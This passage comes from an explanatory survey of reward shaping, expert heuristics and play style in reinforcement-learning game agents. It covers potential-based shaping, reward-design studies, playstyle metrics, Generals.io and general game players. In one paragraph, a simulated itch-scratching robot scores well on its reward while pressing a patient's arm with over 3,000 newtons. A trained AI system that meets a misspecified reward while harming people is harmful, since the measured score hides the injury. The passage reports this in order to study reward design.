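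Setting the final potential to zero also has drawbacks. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if only the goal earns a reward, every attempt that misses it ends with the same return, however close it came. To learn faster, its method keeps non-zero final potentials and gives up the guarantee. Another drawback is that good and bad endings must have the same potential. In an example from *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations, and automatically computed potentials give it a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking one. The best policy stays the same, but these rewards mislead the agent early in training.

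Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If the designer assumes nothing about how the game works or what it rewards, potential-based shaping is the only kind of extra reward for moving between positions that is sure to preserve the best policies. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this does not prove every other bonus does harm. A plain bonus of 0.01 per capture is not potential-based, yet it leaves the sacrificial plan ahead. But the designer can only know this by knowing how often each plan wins, which nobody knows for an unseen game. Potential-based shaping is therefore the safer default for general game playing.

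The theorem holds even if the potential is inaccurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to take potentials from a model that may misjudge positions. But the theorem covers only which policies are best, not how long the agent takes to find one or which one it finds if several are equally good.

### What the agent tries first

Many agents store a *Q-value* for each action in each position. This is an estimate of the return from taking that action and playing well afterwards. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values.

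The proof compares two agents. One receives the shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but each of its Q-values starts higher by Φ(s). After an action a that earns r, the first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to this error:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The second agent's estimates already include the potentials, so its error is:

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

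If both agents have the same experiences, they make identical corrections, so their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action available in a position, so it doesn't change which action looks best. Agents that choose by comparing actions therefore behave identically, including those that usually take the best-looking action and occasionally a random one.

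Shaping gives the agent an initial bias that experience can reverse. In the corridor, suppose square 1 has a potential of 0.2, every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5. A single step left from square 2 raises the estimate for going left to 0.09, while the estimate for going right is still zero, so the agent now favours moving towards the pit. Random moves must take it to the exit once before square 3 gains any value. When it next steps from square 2 to square 3, the estimate for going right rises to 0.225 and the agent switches to going right.

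The corridor's exit is only two steps away, so the agent soon corrects the mistake. In the board game, an agent that gives up three pieces immediately loses 0.15 in shaping rewards and benefits only much later, if the attack succeeds. The sacrifice is still part of the best policy, but it looks bad from the agent's first try. Wiewiora warned about this kind of problem, citing earlier work which found that if the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to reach a goal can grow exponentially with problem size.

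An agent that starts with a low estimate of a strategy is unlikely to discover its value through random moves. Suppose the agent has four actions and moves at random 10 per cent of the time. It then picks any particular action it doesn't favour with probability 0.1 / 4, or 0.025. If an attack needs five such moves in a row, the chance is 0.025⁵, about one in 100 million. If the opportunity comes up once per game, the agent would need about 100 million games to try the attack once. An agent that moved entirely at random would try it about once in 1,000 games, but would play badly the rest of the time.

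The agent can sometimes learn a sequence of moves in stages. If the first two moves lead to a position it values, it can learn those and then explore from there. Shaping speeds up learning by making such intermediate positions attractive. A capture heuristic makes them more attractive when the plan is to win material and less attractive when the plan is to sacrifice it.

How well even a perfect heuristic works depends on the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each square as its potential. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, though their play took much longer to become stable. Those that started at 1 or −1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. When the initial values are too high, each action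 turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. The agent can settle on whichever action it happened to try first if the values are too low.

Müller and Kudenko also found that discounting can give small improvements a negative reward. With γ at 0.99 and a capture lead worth 0.30 in potential, a move that leaves the material unchanged earns 0.99 × 0.30 − 0.30, or −0.003. A move must therefore raise the potential by more than about 0.003 to earn a positive reward. These amounts cancel out over a whole game, but early in training they make patient moves look slightly worse than captures.

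Wiewiora's proof applies to agents that keep a separate estimate for each position. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the proof's conditions unrealistically strict, and Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the proof to neural networks. With a network, the heuristic's effect on exploration is harder to predict because updating the estimate for one position also changes the estimates for others.

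### Strengths the heuristic leaves out

Like Shannon's chess formula, most heuristics are weighted sums of a few chosen features. Two positions with the same feature values get the same score whatever the weights are. If the capture heuristic counts only pieces, a sacrifice that exposes the enemy king scores the same as a blunder that loses the same piece for nothing, and no value of b can give them different scores.

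If winning earns a reward, the agent can still learn the difference, but only from the results of whole games, whereas the material plan is rewarded at every capture. A strategy whose strengths the expert did not list is therefore at a disadvantage, even if nobody meant to discourage it. Potential-based shaping with the same features leaves the best policy unchanged, but such a strategy still gets no help during learning.

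Tuning a reward's weights does not usually add a factor that the reward leaves out. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write a reward, train an agent on it and revise the reward. Most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. In one task, a simulated robot trained to scratch a patient's itch did well on the task's standard reward, although it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. It did poorly on a separate reward based on human preferences. The same thing can happen in a game whenever the reward measures whether something happened but not how.

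### How experts arrive at their rewards

Real designers check the consequences of their choices, unlike the expert in the capture example, who chooses b without doing so. They usually train an agent, watch it and change the reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function this way.

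They then gave 30 experts an hour each to train an agent for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another, and watched them work. Most of the experts were doctoral students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on every step. Its objective is to spend as many of the game's 200 steps as possible without being hungry. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

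The simplest reward gave 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97 per cent of the experts added shaping. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy for each expert's reward and compared it with the best policy for the plain objective, for every placement of the food and water. For 53 per cent of the experts, the two policies performed differently in at least one placement, so the reward did not describe the task. The share of correct rewards was 83 per cent when the food and water were in neighbouring corners and 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

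One expert chose these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to drink for the entire game, even though being satisfied scores highest and being both hungry and thirsty scores lowest. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 on most steps, while an agent that leaves for food risks becoming thirsty on the way, at −1 a step.

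Booth and colleagues traced many of these errors to the experts' habit of setting rewards by ranking how good each state was. During the sessions, 83 per cent of the experts did this, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. In the capture example, an expert with this habit would decide that winning a piece is good without working out how six such bonuses affect the comparison between plans.

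Experts who design a reward by trial and error also fit it to one learning algorithm. Of 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier placements, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert's discarded reward led an agent to stay fed for about 138,000 steps over 5,000 games, compared with only about 1,000 steps when the same algorithm used the submitted reward.

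In a computer experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. An expert who finds a good reward function by trial and error may therefore have found one that suits a particular set of training settings.

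The study covers one small game and measured how long agents stayed fed, not how they played, so it is only indirect evidence about play style. A designer who keeps adjusting the reward until the agent looks competent will tend to stop at the first strategy they recognise as good, and one they don't recognise may prompt more changes. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), an expert compared pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. When both landings succeeded, the expert preferred the more efficient one, such as the faster landing. A reward tuned to match reasonable preferences like this teaches the agent the expert's taste as well as the objective. In the same paper, 10 of the 11 study participants chose intermediate rewards over a sparse reward.

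Better feedback can help people choose rewards. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between rewards for Hungry Thirsty, with and without a number showing how closely each reward's ranking of behaviours matched a person's. With the number, their success rate in picking rewards that trained good agents rose by 41 per cent. This suggests that some errors arise because people can't easily tell what behaviour a list of rewards will produce.

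### Narrowing without a heuristic

An agent trained only to win, without an expert's heuristic, also tends to end up with one style. In the capture example, the sacrificial plan wins more often, so the best policy always uses it and never the material plan. Even if the plans were equally good, an agent that usually takes the best-looking option would soon favour one. Suppose its estimates for both plans start at zero and it happens to win its first game with the material plan. It now prefers that plan. If it chooses at random in one game out of ten, it will play the material plan in 95 per cent of games while that plan's estimate stays higher, and so get much more practice at it.

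In *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) showed a similar effect on an open grid with no heuristic. The agent followed its current policy of walking straight down from the top, with random moves mixed in. Even when half its moves were random, it rarely left a narrow band around that path. Repeating each random action for several steps let it cover much more of the grid.

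To find out what a heuristic adds, researchers have to train several agents on each reward and compare the groups. The table gives the expected result for the two plans, assuming training lasts long enough to find a best policy.

| Reward | Sacrifice wins 70%, material 60% | Both win 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Win only | all agents sacrifice | each agent picks one plan, and chance decides which |
| Win plus 0.05 per capture | all agents gather material | all agents gather material |
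| Win plus potential-based shaping for captures | all agents sacrifice | each agent picks one plan, probably material more often |

When the plans are equally good, agents trained only to win choose different plans, while agents trained with the capture bonus all choose the same one. When the sacrificial plan is better, agents trained only to win all choose it, while those trained with the bonus all choose the worse plan. The result in the last row is harder to predict because potential-based shaping leaves the plans tied and affects only what each agent learns first. Training may also stop before an agent has found the better plan, which would make the result in the last row more like the one above it.

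A reward can also leave style almost entirely open. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that in one set of simulated robot tasks, the standard rewards for walking and crawling allowed very different behaviour. Trained robots flailed wildly, while robots running hand-written programs hopped backwards or rocked in place, and all of them earned at least 75 per cent of the available reward. A robot that learned to flail did so even though the reward also allowed other styles.

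Some games require varied play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat, so the best policy against a capable opponent mixes all three moves. A bonus for playing rock would lead the agent to play it too often, which an opponent could exploit.

A heuristic can also widen the range of strategies that agents find. For the reasons given above, an agent rewarded only for winning may never discover the sacrificial attack, but a bonus for threatening the enemy king could lead the agent to it. Another expert's bonus might lead a second agent to defend patiently. Each agent would still play in one way, but together they would cover more strategies than a pair trained only to win. This is one starting point for methods that deliberately train several styles.

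## What experiments show about heuristics and play style

The capture example suggests that an expert's bonus can draw every agent to the same plan. This is hard to test on real agents because researchers need both a way to measure style separately from strength and groups of agents that differ only in their reward.

### Counting events and coverage

The simplest way to measure style is to count events. For a real-time strategy game, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* suggests recording how efficiently a player spends resources and how varied the player's units are. These counts are easy to interpret, but they miss any difference the expert who chose them didn't anticipate.

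Cilan and Özgövde (2025), in *UBCL*, combined six numbers of this kind into a profile of each player in a two-against-two arena game. Each number runs from 0 to 1 and describes a trait such as aggressiveness, mobility or cooperativeness. An agent trained only to win varied much less on these measures than one trained to match many different profiles, so removing the expert's heuristics doesn't produce variety by itself. The comparison favours the second agent, though, because its training rewarded the same six traits used to measure variety.

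State coverage, the share of a game's positions that an agent visits, needs less expert judgement but still takes some work for each game. *Beyond Playing to Win* (Guerrero-Romero, Louis and Perez-Liebana, 2017) measured how much of each level its programs explored, which required working out the number of reachable squares by hand. Coverage also leaves out what the agent does in the positions it visits, so an agent that fights in every room has the same coverage as one that runs through every room.

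### Comparing choices in the same situation

Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, proposed a measure that needs no list of events. Their *playstyle distance* compares what two players do when they face the same situation:

1. Record each player's screens and the action taken at each one.
2. Use a neural network to sort the screens into a limited number of states, about a million in most of the tests, so that similar screens count as the same situation.
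3. Keep the states that both players reached. In each one, compare how often each player chose each action. The measure used here, the 2-Wasserstein distance, is roughly the effort needed to turn one set of choices into the other.
4. Average the results, giving more weight to states that came up often. Do this once with each player's frequencies and take the mean of the two.

Suppose two players share two states. Their choices differ by 0.6 in the first and not at all in the second. The first state makes up 90 per cent of one player's shared observations and 50 per cent of the other's. The weighted average difference is therefore 0.54 for one player and 0.30 for the other, and the playstyle distance is the mean of the two, 0.42.

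Step 2 matters because the exact same screen seldom appears twice. In TORCS, a racing game, Lin and colleagues tried to distinguish 25 driving styles that differed in target speed and in the amount of random noise in the steering and acceleration. No two recordings had the same sequence of screens, so comparing raw screens identified the right style 4 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With sorted screens, they matched 70 per cent of new recordings to the right style.

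The measure also matched at least 93 per cent of recordings to the right player when people played a second racing game under instructions such as driving on the grass or on the road. Tests on seven Atari games used 20 agents per game, trained with four learning algorithms from five random starting points each. Accuracy in identifying the agent ranged from 80 to 99 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

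Even agents trained with the same algorithm played differently enough for the measure to distinguish them. To show that a heuristic changes play style, researchers therefore have to find larger differences between agents that use it and agents that don't than within either group.

### The newer version, and what it picks up

In 2024 the same team introduced *playstyle similarity* in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, with three changes from the earlier measure. The new measure sorts screens at several levels of detail at once. It divides each distance by the average distance and converts the result, d, into a similarity of e⁻ᵈ, which is 1 for identical choices and close to 0 for very different ones. It then adds up these similarities and divides by the number of states that either player reached, so players who reach different states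 count as less alike.

In the example above, suppose the average distance is 0.3 and each player also reaches one state that the other doesn't. Dividing the distances of 0.6 and 0 by the average gives 2 and 0, which correspond to similarities of 0.14 and 1. Dividing the sum of these similarities by the four states gives 0.28.

On the racing and Atari games, the new measure identified the right player more than 90 per cent of the time from 512 screens and actions, which is less than half a game. The team also tested it on 200 human Go players, using the first ten moves of each game. It identified 97 per cent of them when it compared 100 games with another 100, but only 3 per cent when it compared one game with another.

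The third change lowered accuracy from about 99 to 71 per cent in 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. Two players rarely see the same boards, even if they play in the same style. A researcher who uses the measure for general game playing would therefore need to know roughly how random each game is.

It is also unclear how well the measure separates style from strength. The ten "players" of 2048 were the same agent, saved after every million practice games. The Go players ranged in skill from 1 dan to 9 dan. Some of the successful matches may therefore have come from differences in skill rather than style. Comparing agents with similar win rates would be a safer way to study how a heuristic affects style.

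The learning algorithm also affects variety. The team took 25 games from each algorithm's five Atari agents and counted a game as distinct if its similarity to every earlier game was below 0.2. In Asterix, agents trained with DQN produced 6 distinct games, while those trained with IQN, a later algorithm that accounts for the spread of possible returns, produced 25. In Space Invaders, every algorithm reached the maximum of 25, so the count showed no difference between them. Because the algorithm can change variety, a fair test of a heuristic has to use the same algorithm with and without it.

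A measured style may also differ from the style players think they have. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites a study in which features of people's play predicted how closely they matched personas defined by designers, but not how they described their own style.

### The same programs with four different goals

Guerrero-Romero and colleagues took five sample programs from the GVGAI competition and changed only the heuristic. Programs in this competition aren't given a game's rules but can use a simulator. OLETS and OLMCTS build a tree of possible continuations. RHEA evolves sequences of moves by altering the better ones, RS tries random sequences, and OSLA looks only one move ahead.

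Each program played with four heuristics, which scored the positions it reached in the simulator:

| Goal | Main rewards and penalties |
|---|---|
| Win | 1,000,000 for a win, −1,000,000 for a loss, otherwise the change in score |
| Explore | 10,000 for a new square, −2,500 for an old one, −5,000 for standing still |
| Discover | 1,000,000 for a new type of object, 100,000 for a new kind of interaction |
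| Estimate outcomes | as for discovery, plus smaller rewards meant to spread interactions evenly over the objects |

Experts wrote these heuristics, but the same numbers applied to every game because the heuristics refer to squares, objects and collisions, which all the games have. A reward for capturing queens, by contrast, works only in games with queens. However, the heuristics change the objective. The exploration heuristic gives −1,000,000 for any end to the game, including a win, and the two knowledge heuristics give −500,000 for winning.

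The programs played the first level of 20 games, 20 times with each heuristic. Guerrero-Romero and colleagues ranked them on each game and added up points across games, so the ranks in the table do not always match the order of the averages.

| Program | Games won when trying to win | Level explored when trying to explore | Rank at discovery | Rank at estimating outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | **59%** | **77%** | 4th | 5th |
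| RS | 51% | 75% | **1st** | 4th |
| OLMCTS | 42% | 66% | 3rd | **1st** |
| OSLA | 34% | 54% | 5th | 3rd |
| RHEA | 10% | 28% | 2nd | 2nd |

OLETS was the best program at winning and the worst at predicting what would happen when the player touched an object. RHEA won only a tenth of its games but came second at discovery. A program's win rate was therefore a poor predictor of how well it pursued another goal. RHEA's low win rate may partly reflect its settings, since the researchers thought more tuning could have improved it.

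The programs pursued the goals their heuristics gave them. Using an exploration heuristic that penalised winning, OLETS visited an average of 77 per cent of the reachable squares. But the researchers scored each heuristic only on its own goal, so they did not measure how much of the level OLETS explores when it is trying to win. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how far the exploration heuristic changed its play.

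The experiment also tests only search. These programs work out each move in the simulator and have no trained policy, so a new heuristic can change their behaviour at the next move. A trained agent may keep using the strategies it practised most, even after the reward changes. The study therefore supports the claim that heuristics steer behaviour, but it can't show that they narrow what an agent learns.

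The results from Camel Race show why designers want more than a reward for winning. The player wins by running straight to the right, but none of the five programs won a game with the heuristic that rewards winning. They could look at most ten moves ahead, which was probably not far enough to reach the finish.

### Shaped and unshaped agents in Generals.io

Two studies of Generals.io come closer to testing what heuristics do during training. In this online strategy game, two players move armies around a grid, and the first to capture the other's base, called the general, wins. Each player sees only the squares near their own territory, plus a scoreboard with both sides' total army and land. Land and castles produce new units, and capturing a castle takes 40 to 50 units. The game allows many styles of play because a player can attack early or focus on growth.

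Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent to imitate the play in 16,320 games involving highly rated players, then let it improve by playing against earlier versions of itself. With a reward based only on winning or losing, the agent soon settled into an aggressive style, spending most of its time gathering an army and attacking. Experienced players could fend off these attacks.

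The developers then added potential-based shaping. The potential combined the agent's lead in land, army and castles, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The new agent built up a material advantage and took fewer unnecessary risks. It won 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games against the agent without shaping.

Here the agent without the heuristic had the narrow, predictable style. Potential-based shaping, applied correctly, does not change the game's equilibria, so the unshaped agent had probably not trained long enough to find better play. Straka and Schmid described the two styles from watching the games and did not measure them. Training against earlier versions also made play less exploitable. When they trained the shaped agent against a pool of three earlier versions, the resulting agent won 70.2 per cent of its games against the shaped agent, a similar improvement.

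Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained eight agents from scratch with identical settings, four with the win-or-lose reward and four with shaping as well. The new potential was:

Φ = 0.3 × log(army ratio) / log 1.6 + 0.3 × log(land ratio) / log 1.3

Each ratio divides the agent's total by the opponent's, and each fraction stays between −1 and 1. A 60 per cent lead in army therefore counts as much as a 30 per cent lead in land, and larger leads add nothing. These numbers are an expert's judgement about what matters in Generals.io. Castles no longer count directly. The potential returns to zero at the end of the game, as the shaping theorem requires.

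Each agent trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). The researchers rated the agents on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess.

| | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the shaped agents | about 150 Elo | about 90 Elo |
| Games the shaped agents won against unshaped ones | 75% | 65% |

The shaped agents started slightly behind and pulled ahead after roughly half a day. By 48 hours, their lead depended heavily on the random starting point. Two of the four pairs were level, and in the other two the shaped agent led by 152 and 219 points. Four pairs are too few to estimate the average advantage at 48 hours, but the early gain appeared in all of them.

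The researchers trained their final agent on the win-or-lose reward alone. Training took seven days on four GPUs and gave the agent about ten times as much practice as the agents in the comparison. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial on the public server. It won 189 of 256 games against one of the two strongest human players and 32 of 50 against the other. It also won all 13 rated games against Human.exe, a program that checks about thirty hand-written plans each turn and plays the first one that applies.

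An agent can therefore reach superhuman play in this game without an expert's opinion of how much land or armies are worth, even though its practice games lasted about 730 turns on average. The final agent also won 22 of 23 games against the earlier shaped agent, losing once because of a connection failure. That result doesn't show that the sparse reward is better, because the final agent also had a different network and far more practice. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to keep shrinking with more training, but they did not train a shaped agent for the full week.

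The comparison measured the agents' strength but not their style, so it can't show whether the shaped agents played more alike than the others, or whether the unshaped ones went through an aggressive phase, as their predecessor did.

### The expert help that remained

The sparse agent still needed help early in training, because the two generals begin at least 17 steps apart on a full-size board and an agent that moves at random almost never captures the opposing general. The researchers started training with the generals two to six steps apart and widened the gap in five stages, until they were 17 to 28 steps apart. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60 per cent of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random.

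This curriculum doesn't specify that land is worth more than castles, so it contains less of an expert's idea of good play than the potential does. But someone had to know that the distance between the generals controls how hard it is to win by accident. In another game, the useful setting might be the number of enemies or the length of the level, and some games can't be made easier by changing one setting. Starting the generals close together may also favour early attacks, although the later stages give the agent time to unlearn them.

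The researchers also gave the agent a small reward for keeping its choices varied, so that it wouldn't settle too early on a narrow strategy. When they instead pulled it towards several policies hand-written by experts, they saw no improvement.

### Dota 2 and chess

OpenAI Five reached superhuman play in the team battle game Dota 2 with hand-written rewards. According to Straka and colleagues, it learned without human demonstrations, but its developers designed frequent rewards by hand and had it practise against a changing selection of its earlier versions. Because it combined these methods, its success does not show which of them it needed. A high win rate also does not show whether the hand-set reward weights kept it from finding other ways to win.

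AlphaZero, by contrast, trained its value function for chess on the results of its own games, without a formula like Shannon's. Its success is strong evidence that excellent chess does not require a hand-built evaluation, but weaker evidence about style, because match results measure strength. Players' descriptions of surprising moves suggest an unusual style, but those moves may simply be better.

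A direct test would compare the moves that AlphaZero and a program with a hand-built evaluation choose in the same positions, where several moves are about equally good. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) describes one such measure. It records the board before and after each move and compares how often two players make each kind of change, on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (nothing in common). The paper uses this measure to check how closely a program imitates a particular champion, but it could also compare two programs.

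Chess players disagree about whether individual style would survive perfect play. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes one camp that expects it to disappear as players approach that level. The former world champion Anatoly Karpov claimed to have no style. The other camp replies that most positions offer several good moves, and that a player's style is their preference among them. Even Karpov admitted to favouring clear positions over tactical complications. If the second camp is right, an agent could play near-perfect chess and still have learned only one of several equally good styles.

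### When an expert's heuristic is worth its cost

The best-supported argument for expert heuristics is that they speed up training. In Generals.io, reward shaping gave a clear advantage after one day of training on one GPU, but part of that advantage had disappeared after two days. The final agent trained with sparse rewards used 672 GPU-hours. At that rate, training agents for 100 different games would take 67,200 GPU-hours, or more than seven years on a single GPU. Training for one day per game would take 2,400 GPU-hours, although the agents would be weaker. General game players often have small computing budgets, and a good heuristic helps most in those cases if one exists for the game.

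Heuristics can also prevent play that is easy to beat, as with the early Generals.io agent, or unpleasant to watch. For example, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* describes designers who deliberately narrow an agent's style by penalising twitching, spinning and erratic camera movements, or by limiting its reaction speed to what a person could manage.

The evidence that expert heuristics narrow play in practice is weaker than the argument that they should. In Generals.io, the heuristic appears to have moved the agent from one style to another, and the new style was harder to exploit. Results from Cilan and Özgövde's agents suggest that training only to win can also produce a narrow style.

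A stronger test would be to train ten agents with a heuristic and ten without, choose agents of similar strength, and calculate the playstyle similarity of every pair. If the heuristic narrows play, the agents trained with it should resemble one another more than the agents trained without it do. If it only shifts play towards another style, the two groups should be equally varied but differ from each other. The Generals.io comparison of eight agents took 382 GPU-hours, so 20 agents would need about 960, not much more than the week of training that produced the superhuman agent.

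## Working out the objective from the rules or from play

People wrote every heuristic in the experiments on Generals.io and the GVGAI games. A program that has a game's rules can try to build its own heuristics, because the rules define winning and often include things that matter along the way, such as squares, pieces or money. A program without the rules has to work out the objective from play.

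The early rule-reading programs used their heuristics in look-ahead search and did no training. A learning agent could use the same scores as potentials in potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged even when the scores are poor.

### Finding boards and counters in a game description

GDL, the logic language of the general game playing competition, has a few keywords with fixed meanings, such as *legal*, *goal* and *terminal*. All other names are arbitrary, and the organisers scrambled them during the 2005 competition, so an ordered list of numbers could appear as a list of nonsense words. A program therefore has to recognise a board by how the rules use it rather than by searching for the word "board".

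Kuhlmann, Dresner and Stone (2006), in *Automatic Heuristic Construction in a Complete General Game Player*, described a program that works as follows:

1. It looks for facts that put objects in order, such as "2 follows 1" and "3 follows 2". Any set of facts that forms such a chain counts, whatever the objects' names.
2. It looks for a rule under which something's next value is always the one after its current value. That must be a counter, such as the number of turns played.
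3. It treats every three-part description of the game state, such as "cell, a, 1, white rook", as a possible board, with two parts for the location and one for the contents. It then plays random moves and rejects the candidate if a square ever has two contents at once.
4. It classes an object as a piece if the object is only ever in one place. A black disc in Othello fails this test, because many squares can hold one.
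5. It turns what it has found into numbers: the coordinates of each piece, the distances between pieces, the count of each kind of disc, or the amount of something like money.

The random moves took up the first tenth of the preparation time. In the games Kuhlmann and colleagues tried, the program's list of boards and pieces stopped changing after about three moves.

Shannon's chess formula combines many such numbers with weights. Kuhlmann and colleagues had no way to set weights for an unknown game, so their program made two separate heuristics from each number, one that maximises it and one that minimises it. If payoffs run from 0 to 100, a maximising heuristic scores a position as

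H = 1 + 98V

where V is the number rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The result is always between 1 and 99, so a certain win beats any promising position and a certain loss is worse than any bad one.

Heuristics that minimise a quantity proved useful in the 2005 competition, which included Nothello, a version of Othello in which the player with fewer discs wins. An agent following an expert's rule that more pieces are better would have lost there.

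The program still had to decide which heuristic to trust. At the competition it ran about two dozen of them on almost 200 parallel processes, each of which proposed a move. It preferred moves from searches that had reached the end of the game, then moves from deeper searches. Kuhlmann and colleagues called the choice between heuristics an open problem. In their controlled tests they made it themselves, from their knowledge of each game, and played against programs that searched without a heuristic:

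| Game | Heuristic they chose | Games won | Wins expected from random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothello | fewest discs | 15 of 15 | just under 50% |
| Hallway | own pawn as far across as possible | 15 of 15 | about 20% |
| Farmers | most money | 11 of 25 | about 35% |

The Farmers result could easily be luck. The other two results are convincing, but they only show what the program can do after a person has used expert judgement to pick the right heuristic from the list it generates automatically.

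### Grading how nearly the goal is met

Schiffel and Thielscher (2007), in *Fluxplayer*, avoided the selection problem by building the heuristic from the goal itself. Their program, also called Fluxplayer, won the 2006 competition. A winning condition in GDL is a logical formula that is either true or false, and Fluxplayer calculates how close the formula is to being true.

A line in tic-tac-toe shows the idea in simplified form. To complete the line, a player must fill cell 1 *and* cell 2 *and* cell 3. Scoring a filled cell as 1 and an unfilled one as 0 and multiplying the three gives 0 for every incomplete line, so two filled cells look no better than none. With 0.9 for a filled cell and 0.1 for an unfilled one, the product rises with every cell:

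| Cells filled | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.001 |

A player can win with any one of eight lines, so the program combines the line scores with a matching formula for "or", 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Two lines that each have two cells filled score 1 − 0.919², or about 0.155, nearly double the score of one such line. The program therefore tends to threaten two lines at once, which is good tic-tac-toe, even though no one coded this strategy explicitly.

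The scheme also produces errors. The formula tests only whether the player's own mark is in the cell, so a line the opponent has already blocked still scores 0.081. Looking a few moves ahead corrects some of these errors.

Fluxplayer's real formula differs because plain multiplication fails on long goals. If a goal has seven conditions and all of them hold, the product is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which suggests that the goal is more false than true. Schiffel and Thielscher added a threshold t, somewhere above 0.5, and combined two scores a and b like this:

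- if both a and b are above 0.5, the result is T′(a, b) or t, whichever is larger;
- otherwise, the result is T′(a, b).

A true formula then always scores at least t, however long it is. In place of multiplication, T′ uses a function with an adjustable setting q:

T′(a, b) = 1 − [(1 − a)^q + (1 − b)^q]^(1/q), or 0 if that is negative

With t at 0.9 and q at 10, lines with three, two, one and no cells filled score 0.9, 0.10, 0.035 and 0. With q at 2, lines with one cell filled and no cells filled both score 0, so q determines which positions get different scores. Fluxplayer used a single value of q for every game. A drawback of the threshold is that two equivalent ways of writing the same goal can get different scores.

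Fluxplayer also rates how close a position is to meeting the condition that ends the game. Until the goal is met, it gives positions near an ending lower scores, and afterwards it gives them higher ones. This discourages it from ending a game it has not yet won.

Some conditions allow finer grading. If a piece must reach a certain square, the score depends on how many steps away it is. If a player needs 100 coins, holding 90 counts for more than holding 10. Fluxplayer identifies the boards and quantities involved by checking some relations for their logical properties instead of matching the wording of the rules, so it can recognise an ordering even if the rules express it in an unusual way.

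Schiffel and Thielscher evaluated the method on more than 400 matches from the 2006 competition. Fluxplayer beat its own average in games where the goal was a definite list of conditions and in games that gave points for reaching part of the goal. In games whose goal involved a quantity, it was far ahead of its rivals. The matches covered varied games against real opponents, but they can't isolate the heuristic's effect because Fluxplayer also searched differently from its opponents.

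### Goals that give no sign of progress

A heuristic made from the goal can use only what the goal mentions. Fluxplayer did badly in games with what Schiffel and Thielscher called nondescript goals, whose conditions each have the same truth value in all positions the same number of moves ahead. For example, if a player wins when the game ends on the opponent's turn, the goal gives no reason to prefer one move to another, because whose turn it is depends only on how many moves the players have made. Many of these games end when a player runs out of moves. The ending condition helped in those games, because grading how close it is to being met amounts to counting the available moves.

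Measuring progress towards the goal can also lead a program to play badly. The winner in Othello is the player with more discs at the end, so a program that scores its progress towards that goal will collect discs from the start. In the positions Liu and colleagues compared in their study of scoreboard traps, the player ahead in discs lost more often than not.

Like a capture bonus, these heuristics affect play style because they favour plans that make visible progress towards the goal and undervalue plans that begin by moving away from it. This preference comes from the method, not from an expert in the game, and it applies to every game the program plays. Schiffel and Thielscher measured points won, so it is unknown how strongly the preference shaped Fluxplayer's style.

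### Playing the game out instead

CadiaPlayer, a program from Reykjavik University, won the competition in 2007 and 2008 without grading progress toward the goal. It judged a position by playing the game to the end many times and averaging the payoffs. GDL defines a payoff for every finished game, so this works even if the goal provides no measure of progress.

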